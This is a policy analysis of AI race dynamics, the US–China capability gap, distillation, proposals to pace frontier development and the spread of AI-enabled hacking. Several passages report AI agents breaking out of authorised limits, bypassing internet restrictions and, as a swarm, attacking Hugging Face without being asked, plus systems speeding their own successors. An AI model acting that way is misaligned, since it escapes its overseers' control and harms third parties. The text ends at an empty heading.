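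The reasoning in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) closely resembles the racing models. It argues that if one developer paused while others carried on with weak protections, the least careful would set the pace and the careful one would lose its chance to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation "has not yet arisen" but thought it likely enough to prepare for. Semafor reported that an executive told *TIME* that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead". Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* quotes a company statement to Business Insider that also cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

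In announcing the new policy, Anthropic (2026) also gave reasons besides competition. Its tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, and some of the stricter requirements might be impossible for any company to meet alone. For example, Anthropic quoted the research organisation RAND's judgement that protecting models against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible". A company with no rivals would have struggled with that requirement too, and might also have rewritten it.

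The change is also weaker evidence of carelessness than the dropped promise alone suggests. Anthropic kept its existing protections against the misuse of its models for biological and chemical weapons, which it said it had introduced at reasonable cost. It added regular public risk reports, with outside review in some circumstances. Rivalry contributed to weakening a promise about future conduct, but the episode doesn't show whether Anthropic has skipped safety work it would otherwise have done.

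The new policy makes some of Anthropic's caution depend on other developers. It recommends stricter safety measures for the whole industry, and Anthropic has promised to follow them when it is confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. The July 2026 version still had an appendix of commitments related to competitors. In the racing model, a joint increase in safety is attractive because it slows every team equally, so no team loses its place.

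A clause in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 works in the opposite direction. It allows the company to weaken its safety requirements if another frontier developer, American or foreign, releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. If several developers adopted such clauses, one reckless release could lower standards across the industry. However, the clause only permits OpenAI to weaken its requirements, and its existence does not prove that the company has ever taken less care because of it.

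Both companies slowed development for safety in the summer and autumn of 2026. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a two-week pause in part of the training of its latest models and a hold until 28 August on its largest planned reinforcement-learning run (training by trial and error). In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic announced that it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused other training of its most capable models in September. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests.

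These decisions are evidence against the claim that Chinese competition leaves American developers no room for caution. They are consistent with the racing models' prediction that a developer with a large lead will use some of it to be careful. Chinese developers were six or seven months behind, and two weeks is only about 7% of a lead of six and a half months.

OpenAI's decision to pause is harder to reconcile with the theoretical models. In August 2026, less than one point on Epoch AI's capabilities index separated the best AI systems of the American rivals Anthropic and OpenAI. When capabilities are public, the lead is tiny and there is any substantial enmity between rivals, Armstrong and colleagues' formula predicts almost no safety effort.

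One likely reason is that the formula describes a single race for a permanent prize, whereas a real developer that loses two weeks can still compete afterwards. Another is that the pauses followed incidents in which the companies' own AI agents had broken out of their limits. After such an accident, a company can lose customers and political goodwill and face lawsuits, whereas the disaster in the model harms everyone equally. Anthropic's partial pause in the same summer may also have made pausing less of a competitive disadvantage for OpenAI. Even so, we cannot tell from the pauses how the companies would have behaved without close rivals. They might have stopped earlier or for longer.

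### Which rival causes the pressure

According to Epoch AI, the company with the most capable model changed 17 times between February 2024 and June 2026. The median lead lasted about seven weeks, and every change was from one American company to another.

This record makes frontier development look more like a series of short contests than the single decisive race in the theoretical models. A company that loses the lead can reasonably expect another chance, which should make it less willing to risk disaster for a small advantage. That could change if a developer believed the next lead would be permanent, for example because its AI systems had begun to improve themselves without human help.

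The racing formula can also help compare domestic and foreign pressure. Armstrong and colleagues give every team the same enmity, but their reasoning works for each follower separately. The follower with the smallest value of *g* ÷ *e* limits the leader's safety. Suppose an American leader has an American rival one month behind and a Chinese rival six and a half months behind. The American rival then applies more pressure unless the leader's enmity toward it is less than about 15% of its enmity toward the Chinese rival (1 ÷ 6.5).

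Companies may be less hostile to each other than states are. The staff of an American company might see a domestic rival's victory as disappointing but a Chinese victory as dangerous. But the companies compete fiercely for customers, investors and researchers, and commercial losses can threaten a company's survival even if China is not involved. When Anthropic explained why it dropped the pause promise, it referred to competitors and other developers but named no foreign one.

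The simulation games give some support to both views. Gruetzemacher and colleagues observed races only between companies, especially when governments gave them broad freedom. More often, governments competed through their companies by funding them, buying their services or partnering with them.

Foreign rivalry can also reduce safety indirectly, through government policy. American officials have argued that strict rules would let China take the lead. If such arguments prevent regulation, American companies have to race one another without common rules, even though no Chinese company is close to them. Anthropic cited the political climate as one reason for changing its policy, describing a shift towards AI competitiveness and economic growth. It also noted that safety discussions had made little progress at the federal level.

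This indirect route may be the main way in which the capability gap between the two countries affects the conduct of American developers. It is hard to test, because the same officials might oppose regulation for the sake of economic growth even if China were three years behind. A useful test would compare how officials respond to rules that slow development and to rules that do not. If they oppose regulation mainly because they fear China, they should object mostly to rules that slow development. If they resist both kinds equally, foreign competition explains less of their opposition.

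American law may stop domestic rivals from cooperating on safety. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues that companies may avoid joint safety work because they fear antitrust action, even where the fear is unfounded. Antitrust law forbids many agreements between competitors, including some that restrict output, and a joint pause could look like one of these. Felstead proposes legal exemptions and official guidance for safety cooperation. The United States could adopt these changes without Chinese consent, so if most of the competitive pressure is domestic, it could remove much of that pressure. Slowing both countries' developers would require an international agreement.

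### Whether talk of a race creates one

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at the University of Cambridge, argues that describing AI development as a race helps create one. In the racing formula, the leader acts on what it believes about its lead and its rival's enmity. With enmity of 0.5, a company that is 0.3 ahead but believes it is only 0.1 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.2 instead of 0.6. Its rival sees the extra speed and may take less care too.

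The United States made such a mistake during the Cold War. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were producing missiles "like sausages". Emery-Xu and colleagues recount that the US Air Force privately believed the Soviet Union was far ahead and would have hundreds of intercontinental missiles as early as 1959. The United States rapidly expanded its own programme. When American officials discovered the error in 1961, the United States had 40 such missiles and the Soviet Union had four. Albert Einstein also came to regret his part in the atomic bomb, saying that he would have done nothing for it had he known that Germany would fail to build one.

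One reply to Ó hÉigeartaigh is that rivalry can be real even when nobody calls it a race. American AI companies would still compete for customers if politicians stopped mentioning China. A government that stops talking about a race also can't be sure that its rival will slow down. The launch of Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October 1957 supports this reply. The United States had underestimated Soviet progress, and President Eisenhower had not made speed a priority. Sputnik, rather than exaggerated American talk, changed his mind, and the United States launched its first satellite four months later.

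The release of Kimi K3 in July 2026 made China look closer to the United States in AI than it was. If the appearance of a close rival quickly made developers careless, American companies should have reduced their safety efforts in the following weeks. Instead, OpenAI and Anthropic slowed parts of their training that summer. This is only a rough test, because the agent incidents gave both companies a strong reason to slow down whatever they believed about China.

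## Estimating how much room a lead gives to slow down

The pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026 lasted only weeks. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants a longer slowdown. His September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) proposes that developers keep training models but take enough time to make them safe, while outside evaluators check that they do. He believes that having "an extra year or two" for safety research before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

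Amodei gives two reasons for acting now. The first is that AI systems have begun to speed up the development of their own successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. The second is that in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, although nobody had asked them to. He fears that within six to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

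He also thinks that democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead. In a passage that Qian quotes, he warns that projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party would pull ahead if American companies slowed by more than that. He therefore wants to keep the lead "as large as possible". According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he supports restrictions on selling China advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, and stronger protection against model theft and unauthorised distillation.

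Amodei hopes for an extra year or two, but Chinese models are only six to seven months behind. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper from May, argues that the United States and its allies could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months if they cut off China's access to American chips and stopped distillation. In the paper's favourable scenario, China doesn't match the American models of 2028 until 2029 or 2030. In the unfavourable one, Chinese developers remain a few months behind, and companies in both countries feel pressure to release models without proper testing. The paper presents the longer lead mainly as time for democracies to set the rules for AI. The proposal to use it to slow development came in September.

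Anthropic has a commercial interest here because it competes with both the Chinese developers it wants to restrict and the American developers that a pacing agreement would bind. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic is winning the AI race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A slower race could help the leading company stay ahead. Amodei may still be right, but the estimated size of the lead needs support from someone other than Anthropic.

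### From chips to months

The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, has tried to explain why the lead is as large as it is. ChinaTalk describes the calculation. The top American developers have about 16 times as much AI compute as the Chinese ones, even counting the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Judging by how capability has risen with compute in the past, IFP expects this advantage to produce a lead of about 13 months. It then estimates that distillation recovers about 6.5 months for China, using evidence such as DeepSeek's distillation experiments with its R1 model. That leaves

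13 − 6.5 = 6.5 months,

which is close to the measured gap.

The effect of a slowdown depends on how the 13 months would change with the compute ratio *R*. A common assumption is that capability rises with the logarithm of compute, so that each doubling brings roughly the same improvement. A ratio of 16 is four doublings, which makes each doubling worth 13 ÷ 4 = 3.25 months:

lead from compute = 3.25 × log₂ *R*.

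80,000 Hours compares the effect of distillation to giving Chinese companies four times as many chips. This fits the formula, because four times as many chips is two doublings, or 6.5 months.

If American developers halved their compute while Chinese developers carried on as before, the ratio would fall to 8 and the lead from compute to 9.75 months, reducing the lead by only a quarter. But this would also gain little time, because American developers would reach each level of capability only about 3.25 months later than otherwise. On compute alone, each month of delay shortens the lead by a month, as Amodei's rule implies. To gain a full year, American developers would have to cut their compute to about a thirteenth, which would leave them with barely more compute than their Chinese rivals.

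How much distillation changes the result depends on how it works. It might always move the follower ahead by 6.5 months, or always close half of the gap that compute creates. The table shows both cases, with delays and leads in months.

| US compute | Ratio to China | Delay at the frontier | Lead from compute alone | Lead if copying is always worth 6.5 months | Lead if copying always closes half the gap |
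|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 16 | 0 | 13 | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| Halved | 8 | 3.25 | 9.75 | 3.25 | 4.9 |
| Quartered | 4 | 6.5 | 6.5 | 0 | 3.25 |

The last column is more plausible when the gap is small, because a student model gains little from a teacher model that is hardly better. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* compares Chinese developers to a water-skier, who can briefly go faster than the boat but never overtakes it. If copying closes half the gap, each month of American delay shortens the lead by only half a month. A lead of six and a half months would then allow a slowdown of up to 13 months before China drew level.

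### How firm the estimate is

The starting ratio of 16 is uncertain. Epoch AI's chip data imply a sevenfold advantage, which at 3.25 months per doubling would give a lead of only 9.1 months. Distillation would then need to explain 2.6 months of catching up. The importance of distillation therefore depends heavily on a disputed count of chips.

ChinaTalk's own adjustments, however, suggest a longer lag. It adds two months to the seven-month average gap to correct for release delays, and it suspects that all forms of copying together are worth more than 6.5 months. Added up, these figures imply that China would be over 15 months behind without American help, more than ChinaTalk's estimate of 13 to 14 months. A range of roughly nine to 15 months reflects what is known better than any single number.

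Subtracting distillation from the lead also treats the two as independent, but distillation requires chips too. According to Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), what a student model learns depends partly on how many of the teacher's outputs its developer can get and on the compute available for training. Losing chips would therefore slow Chinese developers' own research and also reduce what they gain from American models.

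A long cut in American compute would probably set American companies back more than the table suggests. Anthropic points out that companies use compute to run the experiments that produce better algorithms. A company with half the chips would discover less each month, so the setback would grow over time. Recursive self-improvement would strengthen this effect, because AI systems doing the research need chips too.

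For a complete stop, the question is instead how long China would need to reach the level at which the Americans had stopped. The measured gap doesn't show this because it covers only the past. As scaling01 notes, the time has to be forecast, using assumptions about compute, talent and how much new AI speeds up research. Extrapolating from past Chinese progress could underestimate it, because Chinese developers made that progress while they could learn from ever better American models.

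### Cutting inputs or delaying releases

ChinaTalk compares two ways to slow down. Governments or companies could limit the inputs to AI development, for example by capping compute or restricting the use of AI to automate research. Or developers could build at full speed but wait longer before releasing each model.

Amodei has moved towards limiting inputs and methods. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he proposes legislation that includes speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, but still rejects a complete pause. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that Anthropic already applies a 14-day version of the speed limit to itself. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* favours moving resources from the riskiest research to work that makes automation safer or spreads the benefits of existing AI. It acknowledges doubt about whether the benefits of pacing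 outweigh the harms.

ChinaTalk expects limits on inputs to shrink the United States' lead but probably not eliminate it. Delaying releases could leave the lead unchanged or even increase it. Suppose an American company finishes a model in January and releases it immediately, and a Chinese company matches it in July. The American company could instead have waited until July to release it.

If the Chinese company gets all its progress from the released American model, it will match that model the following January. The gap between the two releases will still be six months, but the gap between the finished models will have grown to 12. If the company learns nothing from the American model, it will finish in July anyway, and the gap between releases will disappear. If it gets half its progress from the American model, it will finish around October, three months after the American release and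 nine months after the Americans had the capability.

Delaying a model's release protects the public from misuse for a while, but does much less to prevent loss of control. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, so a later release date would not have stopped them. A company can also use an unreleased model to build the next one. ChinaTalk doesn't count release delays as pacing because capability keeps growing at the same speed inside the companies.

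Both kinds of slowdown depend on other American developers. Chinese developers can learn from any strong model they can access, so a delay by Anthropic achieves little if OpenAI and Google release equally good models on time. In *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (2026), Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace warns that the risk would remain almost as high if one major developer refused to take part. Companies would have to agree on what counts as "paced" development and find a way to check compliance. They would also need the government to remove legal obstacles to cooperation, which President Trump has shown no interest in doing. Without such an agreement, the leading developer can slow down only by the length of its lead over its nearest American rival, which has typically been about seven weeks.

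### How much China gains by copying

The case for a slowdown rests largely on the claim that Chinese progress depends on American progress. Most of the public evidence comes from Anthropic's counts of Chinese companies' exchanges with its Claude models. Toner (2026) told the US Senate that Anthropic had reported more than 16 million exchanges by three Chinese companies, using over 24,000 accounts. In June Anthropic accused Alibaba of another 28.8 million, according to Techzine's *Distillation is a major issue for AI labs*. By September Anthropic had counted more than 180 million messages from five Chinese companies over five months, most of them from Alibaba.

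These numbers measure the companies' effort, not how much their models improved. Anthropic decides which conversations count as distillation, and better detection may explain part of the increase. Techzine says the Alibaba campaign may not have succeeded, because newer models hide their reasoning and can give deliberately unhelpful answers when they detect distillation.

An experiment by DeepSeek gives more direct evidence of the effect. The Hindustan Times reports that the company trained a small model on 800,000 examples from its most powerful one, and the small model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6% to 45.8%. But the small model started far behind the powerful one, so the same method would probably add much less to a large model that is already near the frontier.

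Copying may help most with software. ChinaTalk notes that roughly 13 million of the first 16 million exchanges came from MiniMax, whose campaign focused on coding agents. Hiding a model's reasoning gives little protection here, because a developer can still see the code and the actions that produced it, and can run the code to check whether it works. Software skill also matters for recursive self-improvement, since most AI research involves programming. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, warns that Chinese developers make lasting gains from each generation of American models they distil. It cites MiniMax's claim that its M2.7 model helped with its own training (CNAS, 2026). If CNAS is right, stopping distillation later will not undo the progress already made.

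Other analysts think distillation gets too much credit for Chinese progress. Kyle Chan argued in written testimony to a US House committee that it can improve models only to a limited extent and does not fully explain that progress. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* argues that smaller companies distill because they lack data, and expects large technology groups to need it much less. It cited the fact that Anthropic had not caught the large groups distilling, but Anthropic has since accused Alibaba of doing so, which weakens that evidence.

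Ideas also spread without distillation. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* describes researchers changing jobs, gossiping and rebuilding a leader's discoveries from public information. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release. Amodei's slowdown would also slow Chinese developers if they learn from American ones by any route. But under Anthropic's plan for a longer lead, a crackdown on distillation can close only that one route.

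American companies have recently made distillation harder. Anthropic says its new measures have reduced the data distillers collect by 90–99%, possibly at a cost of 5–7% of its revenue. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* reports that simulated attackers recovered hidden reasoning from GPT-6 Astra in 54.0% of attempts, but from the better-protected GPT-6.2 Astra in only 0.2%.

Neither result guarantees lasting protection. Anthropic expects attackers to find ways around its measures, and resellers in China offer access to Claude through foreign intermediaries. Developers can also buy records of ordinary customers' conversations with American models, a practice that Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) describes as hard to stop. RAND's *Countering Model Distillation* (2026) concludes that technical defences alone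 are unlikely to remove the incentive to distil.

The new defences provide a test of IFP's estimate. If distillation takes 6.5 months off the gap and the defences hold, the gap should grow towards 13 months as Chinese developers run out of fresh material. Tom's Hardware projects a gap of nine months, which is consistent with that growth. However, the United States restricted Chinese access to rented chips at about the same time, so a wider gap could be due to either measure.

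ByteDance may provide a cleaner comparison, because its founder, Zhang Yiming, has banned its AI division from distilling other companies' models. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* relays a Chinese report that he thought copying Claude could keep closing the gap but would make it difficult to get ahead. If ByteDance's models keep up with those of Chinese rivals that do distil, copying probably matters less than IFP thinks. However, an assessor would have to allow for ByteDance being much richer than most of those rivals.

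### Objections to relying on a lead

President Trump opposes slowing down because he believes the United States cannot risk losing its advantage. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) quotes his view that "whoever wins AI wins". Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, sides with Trump. China's first response gave their view some support, since its foreign ministry dismissed Amodei's proposal as "fearmongering". But Scott Singer of Carnegie thinks Beijing may change its position if Chinese companies see dangerous behaviour in their own models.

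The strength of this objection depends on how long the slowdown lasts. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that concrete safety demands would affect the race by perhaps 1–2%. If that means 2% less useful compute, the lead would shrink by about three days under the formula above. Amodei's extra year or two would shrink it far more. Even if copying always closes half the gap, a delay of more than 13 months would use up the whole lead, unless the United States had first made it longer.

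Waiting could also delay the most important period of AI development until China is stronger. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* expects the American advantage in chips to be decisive if AI begins to improve itself rapidly in the next few years, but agrees that China will be in a strong position if this happens only in the 2030s. This is a better argument against a slowdown of many years than against one of six months, since Huawei's share of chip production is unlikely to grow much before 2028.

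Qian doubts that the United States would ever use its lead to slow down. When people in Washington said that a longer lead would make them more comfortable with pacing, Qian asked how far ahead was far enough, and nobody had a clear answer. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, has argued that with China only six to nine months behind, "every month counts". Someone could make the same argument with a two-year lead. A government could address this objection by promising in advance to slow down once its lead passed a certain number of months, but Amodei's phrase "as large as possible" doesn't specify a number.

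How the lead grows also matters. Slowing China down gives American developers more room without bringing dangerous systems closer. If the United States gains six months by developing AI six months faster, dangerous capabilities arrive six months earlier, and using the whole gain to slow down only restores the original date. Amodei acknowledges part of this problem in his second essay, writing that being ahead "also accelerates the field".

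A much longer lead might also alarm China. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) asks how China would react to the overwhelming advantage that Amodei wants. The worst response would be a preventive attack. The Chinese government has already threatened "countermeasures" if the United States uses accusations of distillation to contain its developers. Retaliation would make it harder to reach the international agreement that Amodei also hopes for. Anthropic argues instead that China will be most willing to discuss safety when the American lead is large. Yet the two governments took steps towards a hotline for AI incidents in September 2026, when China was only six or seven months behind.

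## Testing whether spread puts dangerous capability in more hands

A lead may give developers time to make their newest models safe, but it doesn't stop anyone from misusing older ones. The usual argument that spread makes misuse more likely is arithmetical. Suppose *n* actors hold a dangerous capability, each has a probability *p* of causing mass harm with it over some period, and they act independently. The probability that at least one of them causes mass harm is

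1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If *p* is 1%, the total is 4.9% for five actors and 39.5% for 50. The 1% is only an illustration, since nobody has measured *p* for any real group.

Actual holders also differ widely in how likely they are to cause mass harm. Adding 45 careful organisations, each with a 0.01% chance of causing it, to the five actors above raises the total risk only from 4.9% to 5.3%. Adding a single group with a 20% chance instead would raise it to 23.9%. Most countries and companies that gain AI capability have no wish to kill millions of people, so a rise in *n* matters mainly if it brings in the few who do.

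Independence is a strong assumption too. A war or a newly discovered software flaw could prompt many actors to attack at once. Suppose that in nine years out of ten none of the 50 actors would attack, and in the tenth each has a 10% chance of attacking. Each actor's average chance is still 1% a year, but the probability of at least one attack in a randomly chosen year is about 10%, far below 39.5%. However, the bad year would bring about five attacks on average, which could overwhelm emergency services that would have coped with one at a time.

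### Mistakes by people who mean well

The actor that causes the harm need not be malicious. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, imagine several agents who all want what is best for everyone, and each of whom can take a certain action alone. The action has a true value *V*, which each agent estimates with some random error. An agent acts if its own estimate is above zero. If *V* is negative, an agent wrongly goes ahead with probability

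*p* = 1 − *F*(−*V*),

where *F*(*x*) is the probability that an error is smaller than *x*. The chance that at least one of *n* agents goes ahead is 1 − *F*(−*V*)ⁿ, which is the earlier formula with this value of *p*.

Suppose the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and *V* is −1. A single agent makes the mistake 16% of the time, but at least one of four agents makes it about half the time. Bostrom and colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse. It arises even though nobody is selfish and the estimates are right on average, because the most optimistic agent decides for everyone.

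Publishing a model's weights is this kind of action, because a developer that holds back cannot stop another from publishing a similar model. By August 2026, eight developers had passed 155 points on Epoch AI's capabilities index. If releasing such a model were as harmful and as hard to judge as the action in the example, the chance that at least one of the eight would release it would be 75%. The chance would be lower if the developers relied on the same safety tests, because they would tend to make the same mistakes. If their errors were identical, it would stay at 16% regardless of the number of developers.

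A national law can remove the unilateralist's curse within one country by giving the decision to a single authority, but the problem remains between countries. Bostrom and colleagues point out that if everyone defers to national laws, the government with the most favourable view of an action is the most likely to allow it. If eight developers are spread across eight countries, eight governments must each make a sound decision about open release, instead of just one. This is the clearest reason why the number of countries, and not just the number of companies, could affect misuse.

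Agents can also reduce the problem without a common authority if each demands stronger evidence before acting alone. In one version of the model, a lone agent should act on any estimate above zero, each of two agents should wait for an estimate above 0.54, and each of four should wait for 1. The agents don't need to communicate, but they must know roughly how many others face the same choice and trust them to be equally cautious. Competing AI companies may find that trust harder to establish.

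The historical evidence for the theory is mixed. In 1859 Thomas Austin released a dozen or two rabbits in Australia, where many others could have done the same, and their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland. But Daniel Ellsberg also acted alone when he leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how hopeless the American position in Vietnam was. Bostrom and colleagues acknowledge that much of what people now see as progress began with someone defying the majority, so their advice might have done harm in the past. They reply that successful mavericks may be easier to remember than failed ones, and that people in earlier centuries may have been too deferential for other reasons. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* builds on their concession that defying the majority has often led to progress.

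For open-weight models, this objection is persuasive as long as the worst outcome of a release is limited. If most releases are beneficial, several independent developers are more likely than one to publish something useful. But a good average outcome is much less reassuring if a single release could contribute to millions of deaths.

### If anyone could do it

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Nick Bostrom took the argument to its extreme by asking what would have happened if anyone could make a nuclear weapon from easily obtained materials. In that case *n* is the whole population, and if only one person in 100 million would use the weapon, a population of eight billion would contain about 80 such people. Bostrom hypothesises that continued technological progress will eventually produce a capability that makes the devastation of civilisation very likely unless the world develops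 much stronger ways to prevent it, such as intensive policing and effective global governance.

Even with wide access to models, AI could create such a world only if attacks were cheap, attackers needed few scarce materials, and defenders could not keep up. If any of these three conditions failed, a widely available model could still do serious damage, but the number of holders would no longer determine the outcome.

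In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner imagines a world in which nuclear weapons need less and less uranium. At first, inspectors could watch a few large stockpiles and enrichment plants. Eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. She thinks trying to keep dangerous AI out of the wrong hands forever would fail in the same way, because the cost of reproducing any given capability falls quickly. A task that needs a world-class computing cluster today may run on a powerful laptop in a couple of years.

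Toner therefore argues that a government can track how close anyone is to human-level AI by watching the few developers who can afford to work at the frontier. But to stop novices from attacking a power grid, it must restrict a fixed level of capability, which becomes harder every year. She accepts that terrorists may attempt AI-assisted attacks and that even one could be catastrophic, but she disagrees that permanent restriction is the only answer.

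### The time defenders have

Toner instead proposes using the "adaptation buffer", the period between a capability's appearance at the frontier and its wide availability. Defenders can see during this period what attackers will soon be able to do. They can repair software, screen orders for synthetic DNA, stockpile protective equipment and plan how to recover from an attack. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) also argue that society should adapt to new AI risks.

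The buffer can begin before the capability exists, if someone forecasts it, or well after it appears, if nobody tests for it. Suppose a closed model acquires a dangerous skill in January and an open-weight model matches it in June. Defenders who forecast the skill the previous November have seven months to prepare, while those who discover it in March have three. Better forecasting can therefore lengthen the buffer as effectively as delaying an open release.

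Defenders get this warning only if the first developers to reach a dangerous capability are looking for it. Pilz and colleagues expect this to be the usual case, since the largest investors in compute lead in general performance. But they warn that a developer that tests carelessly may learn of a danger only after the public has access to the model. Specialised tools are another exception. The protein-structure system AlphaFold needed about a thousandth as much training compute as OpenAI's GPT-3, from the same year, so a small laboratory could build a dangerous biological tool before any frontier company has seen the same capability.

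Slowing the frontier can shorten the buffer between a capability's first appearance and its open release. If the leading developer reaches a capability three months later than planned and an open-weight developer still reaches it on schedule, defenders lose three months of warning. They lose less if the open-weight developer depends on copying the leader, because its model will be late too. The effect of the 2026 pacing proposals on misuse therefore depends on how much Chinese developers learn from American ones.

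Even a long buffer helps only if defenders use it. Toner doubts that society would cope with several new dangers at once, or with AI that advances very fast. A new technique could also suddenly make models that people have already downloaded much better at hacking, leaving no buffer. She also doesn't think the strategy suits the risk of AI takeover, since people have no experience of adapting to machines more capable than themselves.

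### How far open models trail in hacking

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has measured the buffer for cyber attacks most directly. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares open-weight models from 2026 with earlier closed ones on 70 short tasks, with five attempts per model at each task. A person with a technical background but little security experience could typically solve 18 of the tasks, and eight require an expert with at least ten years' experience.

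At every level of difficulty, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 performed about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. DeepSeek V4 Pro matched a closed model that was five months older. AISI also tested whether models could complete a 32-step attack on a simulated company network of about 20 machines. The attack would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older.

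Together, these results give a gap of four to seven months. For open-weight models released between January and September 2025, AISI had measured six to ten months, so the time to prepare seems to have shrunk by about a third. The simulated networks had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, which makes them easier to attack than a well-protected company. On the other hand, AISI did not tune the open-weight models for best performance, as a determined attacker might.

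The cost of an attempt matters as well as the model's skill. At advertised prices, one attempt at the network attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. An attacker could buy about 70 DeepSeek attempts for the price of one Claude attempt. More attempts help if failures are due to chance, but not if the model lacks a skill that a later step requires. DeepSeek V4 Pro did not get as far as a closed model that was seven months older and not at the frontier, so its low price does not make up for its weakness on long attacks.

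UK AISI warned that its results did not show whether open-weight models would match the large jump in hacking ability that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. Kimi K3 did not match it in a joint test by AISI and CAISI, although it outperformed GLM-5.2. According to The Decoder, the leading American models averaged 76.2% on a measure of how far models get in exploiting 41 known browser flaws, and Kimi K3 failed at the hardest levels.

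The next open-weight model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, came closer. It was released in August, and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which includes CAISI, estimated that it trailed leading American systems by about four months in cyber security. The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* also reports an Anthropic test in which GLM-5.3 produced working attacks on software flaws in 12% of attempts, compared with 14% for Mythos. Mythos Preview came out in April, four months before GLM-5.3, so the two estimates agree. Anthropic's result is not obviously self-serving, since it makes a rival's model look almost as good as its own.

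In a separate test by the security company Irregular, however, GLM-5.3 completed only three of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, the best result Irregular has recorded for an openly available model. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten in another assessment with somewhat different scenarios. Open-weight models may therefore catch up faster at single tasks than at long operations. Counting attacks that succeed at least once measures what a persistent attacker might achieve, not how reliably the model works.

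### What attackers have done

In October 2026 the security company CrowdStrike reported a hacking campaign by a China-linked group it calls Vapor Panda. The group used ARTEX, a freely available program that gives a language model hacking tools and divides an intrusion among several AI agents. The Vanguard USA's *CrowdStrike* (2026) reports that the group targeted more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries over 11 days, including foreign ministries, telecommunications companies and defence firms. The group ran the program mainly on a DeepSeek model.

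CrowdStrike told the news site CyberScoop that the attackers had compromised about 140 of the targets. The company had only moderate confidence in some of those cases, and it confirmed further activity inside the networks of nine organisations. The increase in speed is clearer. According to CrowdStrike, a human hacker typically enters up to 40 commands an hour, whereas ARTEX could exceed 1,500. A person still directed the campaign in Chinese.

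This is evidence that AI can multiply what an existing group does, but weaker evidence that spread creates new attackers. Vapor Panda had targeted governments and research institutes since 2021, long before it had these tools. Other uses of ARTEX come closer to showing that spread puts capability in more hands. iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group* reports that Google's investigators had seen criminal extortion groups use the program since late August. CrowdStrike thought a single person in China, rather than a state group, had probably used it against South Korean financial institutions.

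None of this depended on one country's models. ARTEX can apparently connect to models from Anthropic and OpenAI as well as DeepSeek, and Vapor Panda also used a second commercial model that CrowdStrike could not identify. DeepSeek's models are also available through online services, so an attacker who uses one may not have downloaded it. To attribute the campaign to open weights, investigators would need to show that the attackers could not have done the same with a closed model, or that a closed model's developer would have stopped them.

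An earlier espionage campaign shows that attackers can also use closed American models for such attacks. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it calls GTG-1002, had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations. Because Anthropic controlled the model, it could detect the activity and close the accounts, which limited the campaign but did not prevent it.

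ARTEX is an example of how releasing ordinary software can be as hard to reverse as releasing model weights. Its developer withdrew the code in October because people were misusing it, but iTnews reports that copies are still circulating, including a commercial edition.

The attacks were serious, but they involved espionage and theft rather than mass killing. Google's Rohit Nambiar called them a warning shot and found no evidence yet of fully autonomous hacking. Cyber attacks could kill many more people if they disabled power or water supplies for a long time. The campaigns of 2026 show that more people can carry out attacks, and do so faster, but the probability of an attack that deadly is still largely unknown.

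### Models that refuse

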